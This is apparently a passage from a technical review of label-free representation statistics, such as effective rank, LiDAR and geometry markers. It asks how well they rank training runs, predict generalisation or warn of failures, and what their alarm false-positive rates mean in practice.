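RankMe is an older and simpler way to rank runs. Garrido and colleagues varied one setting at a time and kept the run with the highest effective rank, without using any labels. They measured both the rank and ImageNet accuracy at the output of the projector, the extra layers that developers discard after training. In nine searches across three training methods, the chosen run's accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the run chosen with labels, and the largest gap was 1.3 points. Choosing by α-ReQ, a rival statistic that measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall off, gave a gap of 23.5 points in one search.

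Garrido and colleagues recommend RankMe only for comparing runs of the same method, and later work supports their caution. Public models usually come without the projector, so *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* measured effective rank on the final representations of 260 vision models instead. The reliability of every statistic depended on the architecture and the training objective. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest correlated with the accuracy of a linear classifier but not with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The researchers concluded that the ratio had mostly predicted numerical problems in fitting the linear classifier.

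### Signals that improve while the network gets worse

Effective rank rose in the language model that Wang damaged by training it on the same eight examples, and other signals can mislead in the same way. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained encoders without labels on synthetic images generated from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy. Because the numbers were known, Kakati could measure at every checkpoint how well a linear readout recovered them, using R² on new images averaged over the three.

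In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the score rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and the effective rank rose. Kakati followed eleven signals that need no labels. At every checkpoint after the decline began, eight of them, including effective rank, had better values in the declining runs than in the runs that did not decline. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest effective rank lost a median of 0.21 in R², the same as taking the last checkpoint.

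Alarms did little better. Kakati applied three standard methods for detecting sudden changes to every signal. The best combinations, picked after seeing the results, gave a warning within ten epochs of onset in 9 of 26 declines, but also raised alarms in some healthy runs.

Sevetlidis showed with random numbers that effective rank does not depend on what the directions encode. Each encoder lost one combination of the three numbers and kept the others readable. The decline disappeared when Kakati made the shapes in each pair of training images similar instead of identical, but its cause is still unclear. The encoders were small and the images came from one generator, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. A different training method, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, produced no decline on the same images.

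One signal, LiDAR, detected most of the declines by accident. It measures how evenly the differences between groups of images are spread over directions. Kakati had mistakenly built the groups from images with the same energy but different shapes, so the signal followed energy closely enough to change when energy became harder to read. But developers normally don't know the factors behind the images, which they would need to build such groups. LiDAR also rose during the decline, so anyone using it as a quality score would have preferred the damaged checkpoints.

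### Markers for tasks the network has not seen

Accuracy on familiar data may be a poor guide to how well a representation will work for new classes, so an internal statistic is more useful there. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) model their approach on medical biomarkers. They trained networks of five architectures on image sets such as CIFAR-10, then tested how well the representations worked for classifying other kinds of objects. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes could differ markedly on the new ones.

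Two properties of the original classes' representations predicted the difference. One is an effective dimension that gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. The other, called utility, lies between 0 and 1. Low values of both were a warning of poor performance on new classes. Both appear in a formula for the number of randomly chosen directions needed to keep the classes separable half the time:

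N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension, Ψ the utility and R a measure of the spread within each class. With P = 2, D = 20, Ψ = 0.5 and R = 1, N is 40. Halving both D and Ψ leaves N at 40. The original classes would be just as easy to separate, even though both warning signs had got worse.

Chou and colleagues then compared models trained with different recipes, using 20 architectures from a public library that each had an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they worked better on new data. This is encouraging evidence that the two statistics can help in choosing between recipes, though it covers only image classifiers and one kind of new task.

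On a different task, the participation ratio barely predicted accuracy. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tested 26 vision encoders on attribute binding, which means representing which shape is in which position, not just which shapes are present. The encoders had to match pictures by arrangement when the colours were completely different. The participation ratio, divided by the number of dimensions, had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy. An encoder with a ratio of 0.29 scored 27%, while one with a ratio of 0.11 scored 44.6%.

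Chung and Kim found a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy for another statistic, which counts the directions in which a representation moves when the input changes slightly. The three encoders built on ResNet-50 had the highest counts and the highest accuracy. Without them, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.46, so part of the relation may reflect the architecture.

### Early warnings that do not say what is wrong

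A health check must also detect a problem before the usual measurements do. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, fitted ten clusters to an encoder's representations during training and divided the largest variance in any direction by the variance within a cluster. When this ratio exceeds 1, treating all the representations as one group becomes unstable, and the clusters begin to separate.

Yang trained encoders on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs. In one run, Yang removed a step that normally prevents the representations from collapsing. The ratio diverged from that of the healthy run at epoch 2, while accuracy did not clearly differ until epoch 10. The altered run ended at about 25% accuracy, compared with 55% for the healthy run.

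Another run used batches of 32 images instead of 256. Its ratio also diverged from the healthy run's at epoch 2, but it ended at about 70%, well above the healthy run. A developer who stopped every run with an unusual ratio would have discarded the best one. The smaller batches gave the encoder eight times as many updates per epoch, so it may just have been further along in training, with as many updates by epoch 2 as the healthy run would have by epoch 16. Yang ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds afterwards, so the eight-epoch lead is a rough indication at best.

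The local learning coefficient has a similar problem. It measures how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted extra loss decreases. If the coefficient is 1, halving the permitted extra loss halves the volume; if it is 2, the volume falls to a quarter. Some researchers hope to use changes in the coefficient to detect when a network forms a new internal mechanism.

In an informal test on a toy network with a two-dimensional bottleneck, the event to detect was a jump in the effective rank of the weights from about 1.81 to 2. The coefficient was higher at the jump when a clean jump occurred, but a clean jump occurred in only about a quarter of 20 runs that differed only in their seeds. The coefficient also drifted about three times as much under a setting where no jump occurs. It can help confirm a jump seen in another measurement, but it can't reliably detect one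 by itself.

A statistic used as an alarm should also outperform simpler ones. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, estimated how many independent quantities would be needed to describe the recent fluctuations in a logged number. A low estimate from the loss curve gave warning of 22 of 23 loss spikes in small transformers. But a much simpler measure of the curve's roughness, the size of its step-to-step changes relative to its overall variation, gave warning of all 23. Both produced 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates, which would be about 24 in a run of 100,000.

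### How many alarms are right

The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how often runs fail. Suppose that an alarm catches 90% of failing runs and clears 90% of sound ones, and that 5% of runs fail. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 failing runs | 45 | 5 |
| 950 sound runs | 95 | 855 |

Only about a third of the alarms (45 of 140) are right. Stopping every flagged run would discard 95 sound runs along with the 45 bad ones. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 0.6% of unflagged runs (5 of 860) fail.

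If 37% of the runs failed instead, as in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 runs on which Naik and colleagues tested their failure forecast, 84% of the alarms would be right. Runs with more ordinary settings fail less often, so an engineer using them should expect a larger proportion of false alarms. Naik and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to help people decide, and advise against stopping runs automatically.

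Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 65% of sound runs will trigger at least one alarm in ten checks. Requiring a second statistic to raise an alarm too helps if their errors are independent. In the first example, two such alarms would both go off for about 40 failing runs and 10 sound ones, so four in five double alarms would be right. Two statistics computed from the same singular values would help much less.

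A small labelled test can then show which part of the network is at fault. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) train a new linear classifier on the frozen representation and compare it with the network's own classifier head. If the new classifier does much better, the head is at fault. If both do badly, the problem is probably in the representation.

### A significant correlation can be useless for a decision

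A statistic can predict one kind of benefit but not the one a developer needs. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) studied whether to replace a small language model's answer with one from a larger, more expensive model. The models had to judge, in 15 African languages, whether one sentence follows from another.

Ogunade measured how evenly each example's token representations used their directions, with the entropy count on the squared singular values. Within each language, the count had a correlation of −0.127 with the increase in the right answer's probability after switching to the larger model. With 9,000 examples, this was highly significant (p below 10⁻³⁰). But the right answer can become more probable and still be less likely than another answer. The count's correlation with whether switching models corrected the answer was only −0.027, and was no longer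 significant after adjusting for the number of statistics tested.

Pooling the languages was misleading for another statistic, which measures how widely the token representations vary in direction. Its correlation with the increase in probability was 0.296 across all the languages but only 0.061 within languages. Most of its variation came from differences between languages, so it was mainly an indicator of the language.

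None of the signals produced a rule as accurate as always using the larger model, which got 57.7% of the answers right in the 11 languages where the small model did better than chance. The best rule reached 54.5% when it sent 60% of the examples to the larger model. A perfect choice of which examples to send would have reached 68.8%, so there was room to improve on the larger model.

### What to report

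A useful report on a health check states which decision the check is meant to support. For an alarm, the report gives the lead time, the share of failures caught and the number of false alarms, with thresholds fixed before the final test. It also gives the failure rate in the test runs, so that readers can work out how many alarms would be correct in their own runs. For a ranking, the important number is the accuracy lost by choosing the top-ranked run instead of the best one. A claim about choosing between recipes needs accuracy measured under each recipe, including some recipes that were not used to develop the statistic.

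Each setting needs several random seeds to separate its effect from luck. Runs with matched settings show whether the statistic carries information beyond the batch size or learning rate, and tests on other architectures and data show how far the result extends. A developer should compare the statistic with the loss curve and the known settings, since both are already available. Where there are labelled data from the target task, the developer should also compare it with directly measured performance, which is the main rival to optimization readiness as a predictor of plasticity.
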